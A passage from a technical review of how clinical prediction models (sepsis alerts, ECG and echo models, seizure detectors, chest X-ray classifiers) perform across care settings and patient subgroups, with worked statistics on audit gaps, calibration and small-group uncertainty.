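| Admission after planned surgery | 0.84 (210) | 0.91 (55) | 0.60 (199) |

Among the three groups of patients who stayed in the hospital, surgical patients have the highest AUROC under two of the definitions and the lowest under the third. A hospital could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same scores about how well the alert works on its surgical wards, depending on the definition it used. Patients who went home have the highest AUROC under every definition, but the surveillance figure comes from six cases.

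The best threshold also depends on the group. Across all visits, a score of 9 out of 100 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best threshold was 18. This would flag 36% of these patients and catch 69% of their sepsis cases, and about one in five alerts would be correct.

#### The same model at other hospitals

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 adult visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the Epic model to its own records. The researchers did not separate results for the emergency department, wards and ICU, but the four systems differ in where sepsis begins.

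| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

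The AUROC was higher at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. This fits the results by unit, but four systems are too few to rule out other explanations. The Michigan and Oregon data come from large academic centers that treat more complicated patients, while Emory's include community hospitals and MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital.

The last row of the table probably makes the model look better in emergency departments than it is. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. Most of these patients must have been ill when they arrived. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

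Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version of the model and found that 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours of a stay. Scores also crossed the alert threshold most often early in the stay, about 14% of the time in the first two hours and 2% to 3% afterward. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms silence later alerts that would have come nearer the onset of sepsis. A false alarm in the emergency department could therefore leave ward staff without a warning, and an audit that looks at each unit's scores separately would miss this.

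### Why intensive care is often harder

Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline from emergency department to ICU to what they call risk compression. An emergency department sees patients with sprained ankles as well as failing organs, so many are easy to rank by risk. In the ICU, nearly everyone has a high risk and abnormal readings, which makes it harder for the model to tell patients apart.

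Their results within the emergency department support this. Nurses assign each arriving patient an urgency level. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.95 among less urgent patients, 0.88 among urgent ones, 0.86 among emergent ones and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. The share with sepsis rose from 0.1% to 18% across the same levels. The AUROC for less urgent patients is based on only 30 cases, but the drop in the most urgent group is clear, since its interval runs from 0.71 to 0.77. These patients were all in the emergency department, so something other than the ICU itself must be responsible for the drop.

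*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found a similar pattern with a different model at a hospital in Palma de Mallorca, Spain. It compared BIAlert, a random forest trained on records from the whole hospital, with simple bedside scores. NEWS adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and qSOFA uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness.

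| Where the patient was | BIAlert | NEWS | qSOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Surgical wards | 0.945 ± 0.004 | – | 0.51 |
| Medical wards | 0.880 ± 0.009 | – | 0.54 |
| ICU | 0.857 ± 0.061 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the ICU, the bedside scores did no better than guessing. BIAlert did much better than those scores in every setting, but its ICU result is so uncertain that the model could be as good there as on the medical wards, or clearly worse. Its AUROCs are also higher than Epic's partly because the two models were tested differently. BIAlert used data from the 48 hours before a specialist team confirmed sepsis, so it was partly recognizing sepsis that had already begun, whereas the Epic evaluation tested whether the model could warn in advance.

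The Spanish researchers also tested whether each of 61 measurements differed between patients with and without sepsis. In the emergency department 58 did, but in the ICU only 23 did. Heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and white cell count all differed across the hospital as a whole but not in the ICU, where many patients without sepsis also have abnormal values. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only measurement that differed in all nine services.

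The gap between 58 and 23 significant measurements probably exaggerates the difference between services. A service needed only 90 sepsis cases to enter the analysis, and a measurement is less likely to reach significance in a service with few cases, even if it separates patients just as well. The wide margin on BIAlert's ICU result suggests that the ICU sample was small. AUROCs for each measurement in each service would have been easier to compare than counts of significant results.

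How patients reach the ICU may also matter. According to the study of four health systems, earlier research suggests that sepsis that begins in the hospital is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the median time from arrival to sepsis was 35 hours for patients admitted directly and 2.9 hours for those who came through the emergency department.

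### A heart-tracing model in three care settings

The EchoNext model uses an electrocardiogram to find patients with structural heart disease, defined as any of eleven conditions such as a leaking valve, thickened heart muscle or a weakly pumping chamber. Its developers trained it on more than a million pairs of tracings and heart ultrasounds from eight hospitals affiliated with NewYork-Presbyterian, and it had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from those hospitals. They later released a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, with 100,000 tracings. It also uses the patient's age and sex.

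*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, without retraining, on one tracing from each of 45,878 patients of a Boston hospital. The AUROC was 0.790 (0.786–0.794), compared with 0.820 on the model's own test set from New York. The calibration slope in the table is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are spread too widely, with high predictions too high and low ones too low.

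| Care setting at the time of the tracing | Patients | Prevalence | AUROC (95% CI) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 11,195 | 36.9% | 0.796 (0.787–0.805) | 0.99 |
| Emergency or acute | 13,191 | 44.4% | 0.785 (0.778–0.793) | 0.93 |
| Ward or ICU | 21,492 | 54.3% | 0.773 (0.767–0.780) | 0.90 |

The order is the same as for the sepsis models, with the best results among the least ill patients, but the differences are much smaller. The drop from outpatients to hospital patients is 0.023, compared with 0.030 between New York and Boston.

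#### Which of these gaps are real

The intervals for the emergency and ward-or-ICU groups overlap between 0.778 and 0.780. As explained earlier, overlapping intervals do not show that a gap could be chance, so the gap needs its own interval. Each patient appears in only one group, so the formula for independent groups applies. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives the standard errors:

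SE (emergency) = (0.793 − 0.778)/3.92 = 0.0038

SE (ward or ICU) = (0.780 − 0.767)/3.92 = 0.0033

SE (gap) = √(0.0038² + 0.0033²) = 0.0051

The gap is 0.785 − 0.773 = 0.012, and 1.96 standard errors is 0.010, so the interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.022. The same steps give the other two gaps:

| Comparison | Gap | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient minus emergency | 0.011 | −0.001 to 0.023 |
| Emergency minus ward or ICU | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 |
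| Outpatient minus ward or ICU | 0.023 | 0.012 to 0.034 |

These intervals come from published figures rounded to three decimals. The interval for the gap between outpatients and emergency patients only just includes zero, and the unrounded figures could move its lower end to either side of zero. The interval for the gap between emergency and hospital patients would still exclude zero in the least favorable case, but only barely. The p-value for that gap is about 0.018, slightly above the Bonferroni limit of 0.017 for three comparisons. Only the gap between outpatients and hospital patients is beyond reasonable doubt.

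The gap between outpatients and hospital patients is small in practice. The model ranks a random patient with heart disease above a random patient without it about 80% of the time among outpatients and 77% of the time among hospital patients. A hospital would gain more by checking its threshold in each setting, because prevalence and calibration also differ.

The audit can't show how the model performs in intensive care alone because it pools ICU patients with ward patients. ICU patients make up about a third of the combined group. If the model ranked ward patients as well as it ranked emergency patients, the ICU figure would have to be about 0.75 to produce the published average. If the model performed equally well on wards and in the ICU, the ICU figure would be 0.77.

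#### Age, sex and race

The model's performance fell more with age than with care setting.

| Age | Patients | Prevalence | AUROC (95% CI) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.91 |
| 65–79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 (0.743–0.758) | 0.84 |
| 80 and over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 (0.722–0.742) | 0.79 |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 0.041, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.05. The figures for all three age groups are lower than the overall 0.790 because of the pooling effect described earlier. Hospital patients may also be older than outpatients, so age could explain part of the difference between care settings. A table of care settings within each age band would show whether it does.

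The AUROC was 0.801 in women and 0.778 in men, with an interval for the difference of about 0.015 to 0.031. Among the racial and ethnic groups, it ranged from 0.778 in Hispanic patients to 0.806 in Asian patients, but those are the two smallest named groups, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The researchers think case mix is the most likely reason for the pattern by age and setting. They note that the original EchoNext model also did worse in older patients, which suggests that the task is harder in older patients.

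#### Eleven misleading percentages

The model's average predicted risk of any structural heart disease was 44%, close to the observed 47%, but its predictions for the eleven individual conditions were poorly calibrated. For fluid around the heart, the average predicted risk was 39%, although only 0.6% of patients had a moderate or larger amount. The average predictions for all eleven conditions lay between 28% and 42%, even though the share of patients affected ranged from 0.6% to about 20%.

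The errors were about as large on the model's own test set, so they come from the model and not from the new hospital or any one care setting. The researchers corrected most of them without using any local results, by adding a constant to each prediction on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds + log-odds of the condition in the training data

A raw prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the adjustment changes it to the condition's prevalence in the training data. The ranking of predictions does not change. A clinic or an ICU where the condition is much rarer or much more common than in the training data would still need its own adjustment.

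### A weak heart in the cardiac ICU

The study by Jentzer and colleagues is older, with patients from 2007 to 2018, but it is one of the few evaluations of a general heart-tracing model in intensive care. The Mayo Clinic developed the model to detect a weakly pumping heart. According to Carter and colleagues, its developers reported an AUROC of 0.93 in a general group of patients, with 86.3% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity. In 5,680 patients in Mayo's cardiac ICU, 34% of whom had the condition, the AUROC was 0.83 (0.82–0.84).

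The two figures are not strictly comparable because the original study counted an ejection fraction of 35% or less as weak, while the ICU study used a cutoff of 40%. But the ICU patients came from the institution where the model was developed, which should have helped its performance.

Later tests outside Mayo support the higher figure for general patients. Carter and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.92 at four other American sites, using a newer version of the software and the 40% limit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a meta-analysis, combines that study with four other external tests of similar models, with 101,875 patients in all. The pooled AUROC was 0.89, with 86% sensitivity and 79% specificity. Prevalence in those five studies was between 6% and 16%, so none resembles a cardiac ICU.

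Anumana, which sells the software, funded the multisite study, and several of the researchers have a financial interest in it. Mayo had sole access to the data and did the analysis. The study also excluded 2,040 of 16,000 tracings because they failed the software's quality checks, mostly due to filter settings on the recording machine. Counting all of them as errors would lower sensitivity from 84.5% to 76.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%.

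#### How much of the drop is case mix

Carter and colleagues' counts can be used to estimate how much worse the software would do in an ICU only because the patients are different. Its alerts depend on how weak the heart is, and a heart just above the 40% limit looks much like one just below it. The last column of the table assumes that ejection fractions in the cardiac ICU are normally distributed, with the published mean of 48% and standard deviation of 16%.

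| Ejection fraction | Patients flagged by the software | Share of patients in routine care | Estimated share in the cardiac ICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or less | 92% | 3.9% | 13% |
| 31–40% | 77% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 41–49% | 51% | 6.6% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 14% | 85.5% | 45% |

In routine care, nearly all patients without the condition have a clearly normal heart. In the cardiac ICU, about a third of patients without the condition are in the borderline band, where the software flags half of patients. If the software flagged the same share of patients in each band in the ICU as in routine care, specificity would fall from 84% to about 73%, while sensitivity would stay at about 83%.

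The ICU study reported 73% sensitivity and 78% specificity, at a different threshold. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 168 points in routine care, 157 in the estimate and 151 in the ICU study. Case mix could therefore explain about two thirds of the drop from routine care to the ICU. This figure is rough because the ICU study used an earlier version of the model.

The mix of patients probably explains the rest. More than half of the ICU patients had an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart that changes the tracing. The AUROC was 0.80 in those patients and 0.86 in the others. It was also higher in men than in women (0.84 and 0.79) and in patients under 70 than in older ones (0.85 and 0.80).

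The multisite study found a similar weakness outside intensive care. In patients with a history of heart failure or a heart attack, the software had high sensitivity but low specificity. More than 17% of these patients had a weak heart, so over 38% of the alerts were correct, compared with 30.5% overall. Sensitivity was also lower in patients under 40, and specificity was lower in the oldest patients.

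### Models that hold up in intensive care

A model does not always do worse in the ICU. In *Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Events Among Hospitalized Children*, Strutz, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed pCREST, a single model for a children's emergency department, wards and ICU. Whenever staff record a vital sign or laboratory result, it predicts whether the child will die or need a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure within the next 12 hours.

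The researchers trained pCREST at two hospitals in the Chicago area and tested it on 41,649 admissions in Madison, Wisconsin, where 6.1% of the children had the kind of event it predicts. Its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 for two scores designed for wards. To catch 80% of the children with an event, pCREST needed six alerts for each correct one, while the ward scores needed nine and eleven.

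Two results suggest that the ICU was not much harder for the model. The researchers plotted the share of observations that would trigger an alert against sensitivity, and the curves were similar in all three units. Because events were rare, nearly all alerts were false, so at a given sensitivity the model would raise about as many false alarms per observation in each unit. The researchers also trained a separate model for each unit. The hospital-wide model did as well as these in the emergency department and the ICU, and better on the wards.

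The design of the outcome may explain part of this. Strutz and colleagues excluded observations from the 24 hours after a child went on a ventilator or received drugs for blood pressure. This removed many of the sickest children in the ICU, for whom a warning would come too late. The remaining children were probably more varied and so easier to rank. Strutz and colleagues also excluded newborn intensive care.

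The unit where the child is staying was the second most important input, after the concentration of oxygen the child was breathing. The model can therefore treat the same heart rate differently on a ward and in an ICU, but part of the overall AUROC may also come from telling units apart. In Madison, 27% of the children who had an event started their stay in the ICU, compared with 7% of the others.

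The published confidence intervals for pCREST and the ward scores are too narrow because Strutz and colleagues applied DeLong's method to individual observations, ignoring that many come from the same child. The interval for the weaker ward score is 0.70 to 0.70. With one score per child and 2,543 children who had an event, it would be about 0.69 to 0.71, and the interval for pCREST would be about 0.85 to 0.87. The conclusions would not change here, but the same method could make a difference between units with fewer events look significant when it is not.

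Models built for intensive care can score well there. Dutta and colleagues cite DeepAISE, a sepsis model from Emory University with an AUROC of 0.90 in the ICU. Its developers tested it on past records in which 5.6% of patients had sepsis, so the result does not show that DeepAISE would beat Epic's model on the same patients. It does suggest that some sepsis models can score above 0.76 in an ICU.

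### Seizure detectors and recording conditions

Care settings also differ in how staff record data. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and software can search long recordings for seizures. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) tested four seizure detectors on public recordings from Temple University Hospital, from Siena in Italy and from CHB-MIT, a collection of children's recordings. They used only recordings that had not been used to train a detector.

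Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision)

| Detector | Recordings | Seizures per 24 hours | Sensitivity | False alarms per 24 hours | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet | Temple | 64 | 64% | 11 | 0.71 |
| EventNet | Siena | 8 | 55% | 7 | 0.46 |
| EEGNet | Temple | 64 | 58% | 28 | 0.57 |
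| EEGNet | Siena | 8 | 66% | 7 | 0.51 |
| EEGNet | CHB-MIT (children) | 5 | 76% | 74 | 0.09 |
| EEGWaveNet | Temple | 64 | 47% | 74 | 0.36 |
| EEGWaveNet | Siena | 8 | 77% | 140 | 0.08 |

Much of the fall in F1 from one collection to another comes from seizures being rarer in some collections, which lowers precision. EEGNet found a larger share of the seizures in the children's recordings than at Temple. If seizures had been as frequent in the children's recordings as at Temple, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, its F1 would have been about 0.52 instead of 0.09. With the same adjustment, EventNet's F1 at Siena would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.46.

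Sensitivity and false alarms per day are easier to compare between settings. EEGNet produced about three false alarms an hour in the children's recordings, more than twice the rate at Temple and too many for any ward to tolerate. The patients' age, the hospital and the arrangement of the electrodes all differed between the two sets of recordings, so the study can't show which of them was responsible.

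Mohammadi and Zarei also altered the recordings to imitate common problems. The most dangerous was slow electrical noise like that from a poor or drying electrode contact, which is probably more common in monitoring that lasts for days than in a short clinic recording. At the highest noise level, EEGNet's sensitivity at Temple fell from 58% to 3%. False alarms also fell, to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would see a quiet monitor and have no reason to suspect a fault.

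The cause was a routine step in the software. EEGNet divides each channel by its standard deviation, so that all recordings have a similar scale. If the brain signal has standard deviation σₛ and the noise σₙ, this step shrinks the brain signal by the factor

g = 1/√(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)

With noise three times as large as the signal, g is 0.32. A later filter removes the slow noise, but the seizure signal stays at about a third of its normal size, so the detector misses it. Filtering before dividing would reduce the problem.

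Some differences between recording sites are equally easy to fix. When Mohammadi and Zarei removed frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 40 Hz from the Siena recordings, EventNet produced 41% fewer false alarms and its F1 rose to 0.61, without retraining.

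## Groups that are small, combined or unrecorded

Some groups are too small to assess in an audit, even when the test data look large. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, tested two models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, from ultrasound scans. The dataset has 599 labeled scans from a Boston hospital, 505 of them from white patients, and comes with three preset test sets of 120 scans each.

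The table shows results for SAMIL, the model trained on this dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average share of correct answers across three categories (no, early and significant stenosis), so guessing gives about 33%.

| Patients | Scans in each test set | Balanced accuracy | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100–106 | 74% | 63–84% |
| Asian | 6–7 | 60% | 33–100% |
| Black | 4–5 | 63% | 0–100% |
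| Latino | 3–8 | 89% | 33–100% |

The interval is 21 points wide for white patients and at least 67 points wide for every other group. For Black patients it covers every possible result, so the audit cannot show whether the model works for them.

With so few scans, even the method of computing the interval matters. The other model, PanEcho, ranked the Black patients' scans perfectly in all three test sets, yet its published AUROC for them averages 0.82, with an interval from 0 to 1. Resampling perfectly ranked scans cannot produce a ranking error, so the low values probably come from resamples that contained only sick or only healthy patients, for which AUROC is undefined.

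Feeney and colleagues found race data for only three of six public collections of heart ultrasounds, and they had to add or improve the data themselves for two of those three. One of the three has 4,579 patients, including four who are American Indian. At that rate, a collection would need about 114,000 patients to include 100 American Indian patients, so Feeney and colleagues suggest deliberately recruiting patients from such groups.

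None of the collections records gender separately from sex, and patients of more than one race have to appear under a single heading. The label "Other" can also hide a group. When Feeney and colleagues checked the hospital records of patients labeled "Other" in the Boston data, they found mostly Asian patients and patients with no recorded race.

### Young patients on chest X-rays

The best-known evidence on underserved groups comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), whose interpretation Bernhardt and colleagues disputed. In that study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also trained models on their three X-ray collections combined (707,626 images). The table shows which age groups had the highest underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients the models labeled "no finding".

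| Collection | Most underdiagnosed age group | Most underdiagnosed age group among women |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14, National Institutes of Health | over 80 | 0–20 |
| All three | 0–20 | 0–20 |

The youngest patients were among the worst served, but few of them were children. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found no images from patients under 18 in MIMIC-CXR, so the "0–20" group there must consist of people aged about 18 to 20. The National Institutes of Health collection has 5,402 images from patients under 18. But its hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, so those children are unlikely to resemble the patients of an ordinary children's ward.

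*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) examined the "no finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and concluded that label errors were a significant problem and might explain part of the difference between age groups. Poor ranking within some age groups may also contribute. In CheXpert, a model in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had an AUROC of 0.60 in patients under 40, 0.88 at ages 40 to 64 and 0.75 in older patients.

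Yang and colleagues compared radiologists with CheXzero, a newer kind of model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than theirs did. Because the radiologists read the same images, harder cases in one group cannot fully explain the model's larger gaps. On MIMIC-CXR, the model underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 most often.

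Some p-values in the comparison with radiologists are below 10⁻²⁰⁰, but the comparison is less certain than they suggest. If the 666 images have the same racial makeup as the whole collection, only about 36 came from Black patients. The p-values are probably so small because they come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap redraws with each other. P-values calculated this way shrink as the analyst adds redraws, even though the number of patients stays the same.

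Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, and took this as evidence that the models selectively underdiagnose them. The same pattern would appear if those groups' scores were lower overall. Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern between racial groups in Boston. Among patients under 40, the typical model detected a finding in 50 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients who had it, against 70 of 100 from white patients. It raised false alarms in 13 of 100 X-rays for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 of 100 for white patients. Training on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category did not narrow the gaps in false alarms.

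Separate thresholds for each group could correct such a shift, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that a small group has too few patients to set one accurately. They also point out that each added trait multiplies the number of thresholds, and that people may record their race differently at different times.

### Combined groups

An audit that checks one trait at a time can miss a failure in patients with a particular combination of two traits. Suppose a hospital has 420 patients with a condition, and a model detects 85% of cases in every group except children in intensive care, where it detects 40%.

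| | Ward | Intensive care | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 170 of 200 (85%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
| Children | 85 of 100 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 93 of 120 (78%) |
| All ages | 255 of 300 (85%) | 93 of 120 (78%) | 348 of 420 (83%) |

The row for children and the column for intensive care both show 78%, a modest shortfall, but the model misses 12 of the 20 sick children in intensive care.

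Audits have found larger gaps in combined groups. In the 2021 X-ray study, the models underdiagnosed patients under 20 most often if they were also female, Black or insured by Medicaid. Roller and colleagues tested a model that predicts death in intensive care and reported an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.61 for all patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of that drop occurs because this measure falls when deaths are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 13% overall. The AUROC differed much less, at 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 for all patients.

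The difficulty is that combined groups shrink quickly. Starting from 10,000 patients, with invented but plausible shares:

| Group | Share of the group above | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | | 10,000 |
| Under 18 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Under one year | 15% | 300 |
| In intensive care | 20% | 60 |
| With the condition | 10% | 6 |

If an audit of 10,000 patients includes six infants in intensive care who have the condition, and the model detects five of them, its sensitivity for that group is 83%, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 97%. At that rate, an audit would need about 167,000 patients to include 100 such infants. An audit that crossed five age bands with four care settings, two sexes and five racial groups would have 200 cells. With 10,000 patients, the average cell would contain five people with the condition, and many cells would contain none.

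Roy and colleagues ran into this limit in their simulations. Their smallest combined group, uninsured Black patients, had 30 people in the test data. Combinations of race and insurance showed the largest gaps in the study, averaging 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the smallest of these groups had about three patients with the condition, so by their formula a gap would have had to reach 1.02 to be reliably detected, which is impossible on that scale. They left the combinations untested.

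Pooling data from several hospitals gives each subgroup more cases but can create false gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial gap in AUROC within either hospital, but when they pooled all hospitals, they found a significant gap in 40 of their 117 X-ray models. The racial groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions, so the pooled comparison partly measured a difference between hospitals. An auditor with limited data does better to name a few combinations in advance, such as infants in intensive care for a hospital with a newborn unit, and collect enough cases for those.

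### Groups that nobody recorded

A model may also fail in patients who share something that no database field records, such as a type of implant. Subgroup discovery uses an algorithm to look for such groups. Bissoto and colleagues applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays.

1. They trained the model on 178,684 images.
2. For each remaining image, they recorded the model's score and a numerical description of the image from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on ordinary pictures and captions.
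3. On 22,263 validation images, a clustering algorithm grouped images with similar descriptions and scores. It found 15 groups without using the correct diagnoses.
4. They assigned 22,281 separate test images to these groups and measured the model's performance in each.

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups (0.61 to 0.90 in the paper's abstract) and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded traits such as age, sex and type of X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the gaps are larger between discovered groups than between groups defined by recorded traits.

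That conclusion depends heavily on one group, which had an accuracy of 0.61. In this group, the model classified about 98% of both the sick and the healthy patients as positive. The algorithm partly sorts images by the model's score, so it put many of the positive predictions in this group, and the 0.61 mostly means that 61% of those predictions were correct. Without this group, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, which is hardly wider than the range for recorded traits.

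Many images in the discovered group with the second-lowest accuracy showed pacemakers, which suggests that the model was using the device as a sign of an enlarged heart. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

Describing a discovered group in words can be misleading. In one group, associated with heavy men, the model detected about 10% of enlarged hearts, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could check such patients by hand. But among all patients with a body mass index above 40, the model detected 47% of enlarged hearts, the same as its overall rate, so weight alone does not identify the patients it fails. Several groups had no clear description, and when the researchers replaced CLIP with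 a version trained on biomedical images, the algorithm produced different groups, some of them linked to lung disease.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

An algorithm that searches for weak subgroups examines a great many, and even if all of them are equally good, the worst will look weak by chance. If it examines 100 subgroups, each with 50 sick patients and a true sensitivity of 80%, the lowest measured sensitivity will be about 65%. When that same subgroup is tested on 50 new sick patients, the expected result is 80%, because the first result was low only by chance.

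The auditor must therefore fix the group before looking at the fresh data. Bissoto and colleagues partly followed this rule by defining their groups on validation images and measuring them on test images. Choosing the worst of the 15 test results still favors groups that scored badly by chance, though much less than choosing from all possible groups. They also calculated their intervals as if every image were independent, although several images may come from one patient.

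Even in an audit of a few recorded groups, chance can widen the reported gap between the best and the worst. In the Boston data, the median AUROC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.060. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of 0.046.

### Planting a gap and breaking the audit

On real patients, nobody knows the true gap between groups, so an audit's result can't be checked against it. Roy and colleagues built KAISEN to test the audit itself. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, with 15 traits such as age, race, income and insurance. They created a gap either by inflating some of a disadvantaged group's inputs, so that the model misjudged its risk, or by reversing the recorded outcomes of about 40% of uninsured patients, as poor record keeping might. They then tested the audit under conditions that violated its assumptions.

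| Part of the audit | When it fails | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test for a gap | The smallest group has few patients with the condition | "Not significant", as if there were no gap |
| Average calibration error | Predictions are badly wrong in one range of risk | A small average error |
| Diagnosis of the cause | The model and the labels are both at fault | Only one cause |
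| Diagnosis of the cause | The auditor tests the wrong inputs | "No material disparity", or blame on the labels |
| Repair by recalibration | Hospitals need equal error rates, not accurate percentages | Better calibration, even if the error gap widens |
| Monitoring over time | The gap already fluctuates a lot | No alarm |

The output contains no warning for the auditor in any of these cases. For 12 of the 15 traits, the gap was smaller than the test could reliably detect, so Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside every result. They also found that the calibration error in the worst range of risk was about five times the average error. Some of that difference is noise, because this range was also chosen for being the worst, in this case out of ten.

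The method for diagnosing the cause of a disparity failed most completely. It replaces a group's values on suspect inputs with those typical of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether the group's recorded outcomes disagree with the predictions unusually often. With one planted cause and the right inputs, it was correct in all 144 cases. When Roy and colleagues gave it unrelated inputs, it missed the faulty model in all 48 cases, reporting no disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity to the labels in 12. The perfect score is also optimistic because the method compares each result with a simulation that has no planted gap, and no hospital has a gap-free copy of its patient data.

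For monitoring, Roy and colleagues measured the gap in successive windows of 1,200 patients and kept a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − usual gap − 0.005)

The system raises an alarm when the total passes a limit that depends on how much the gap normally varies. At the middle setting, it detected 40 of 48 planted changes, after an average of 2.5 windows, or about 3,000 patients. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The gap varied most in that second population, so its limit was the highest and real changes were harder to detect. A hospital therefore cannot simply copy another hospital's alarm limit.

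### Disagreement between equally good models

Adu Bonsu proposes another way to find vulnerable groups, based on predictive multiplicity, where several models perform about equally well overall but make different predictions for particular patients. If the models' AUROCs differ widely in one subgroup, the care of its patients depends on which model the hospital happened to choose.

The framework counts models as equally good if their overall AUROC is within 0.02 of the best one. The largest AUROC difference between any two of them in a subgroup is the subgroup's true disagreement, and any single pair gives a lower limit for it. An index then combines the observed difference with the death rate π in the subgroup:

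D = AUROC difference / 0.30

M = 1 − exp(−3π)

V = 0.25 D + 0.25 M + 0.5 D × M

For example, a difference of 0.10 and a death rate of 10% give D = 0.33, M = 0.26 and V = 0.19. The last term raises the index most when the models disagree about patients who are also likely to die. But V also depends on the death rate itself, so a subgroup in which half the patients die would score 0.19 even if the two models had identical AUROCs.

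Adu Bonsu compared two models across 158 subgroups, a random forest with an AUROC of 0.802 and a weaker logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.753. Because their performance differed, Adu Bonsu treats the result as a disagreement between two particular models, with no guaranteed lower limit. Gradient-boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.791, so pairing them with the random forest would have met the condition of similar performance.

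Nine subgroups had a difference clearly above the preset minimum of 0.05, and eight of them involved heart diagnoses. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, 0.31, but there were only 581 of them. Only the broad group of 3,386 heart patients was large enough for a firm result, and no subgroup met all the conditions for high priority. Adu Bonsu also compared the subgroups' ranking by the index on the test patients with their ranking by AUROC difference on a separate set, and found almost no correlation (0.03).

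In one simulation, the index ranked a planted vulnerable subgroup first in 75% of runs, compared with 11% for the AUROC difference alone. This supports the formula in the situation it was designed for. However, the index can miss errors that both models make, and changing the formula would not fix this. If both models learned only from adults, they might make the same mistakes in infants, and the index would show no disagreement. The youngest age band in Adu Bonsu's study included everyone under 40.

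### From simulated patients to real ones

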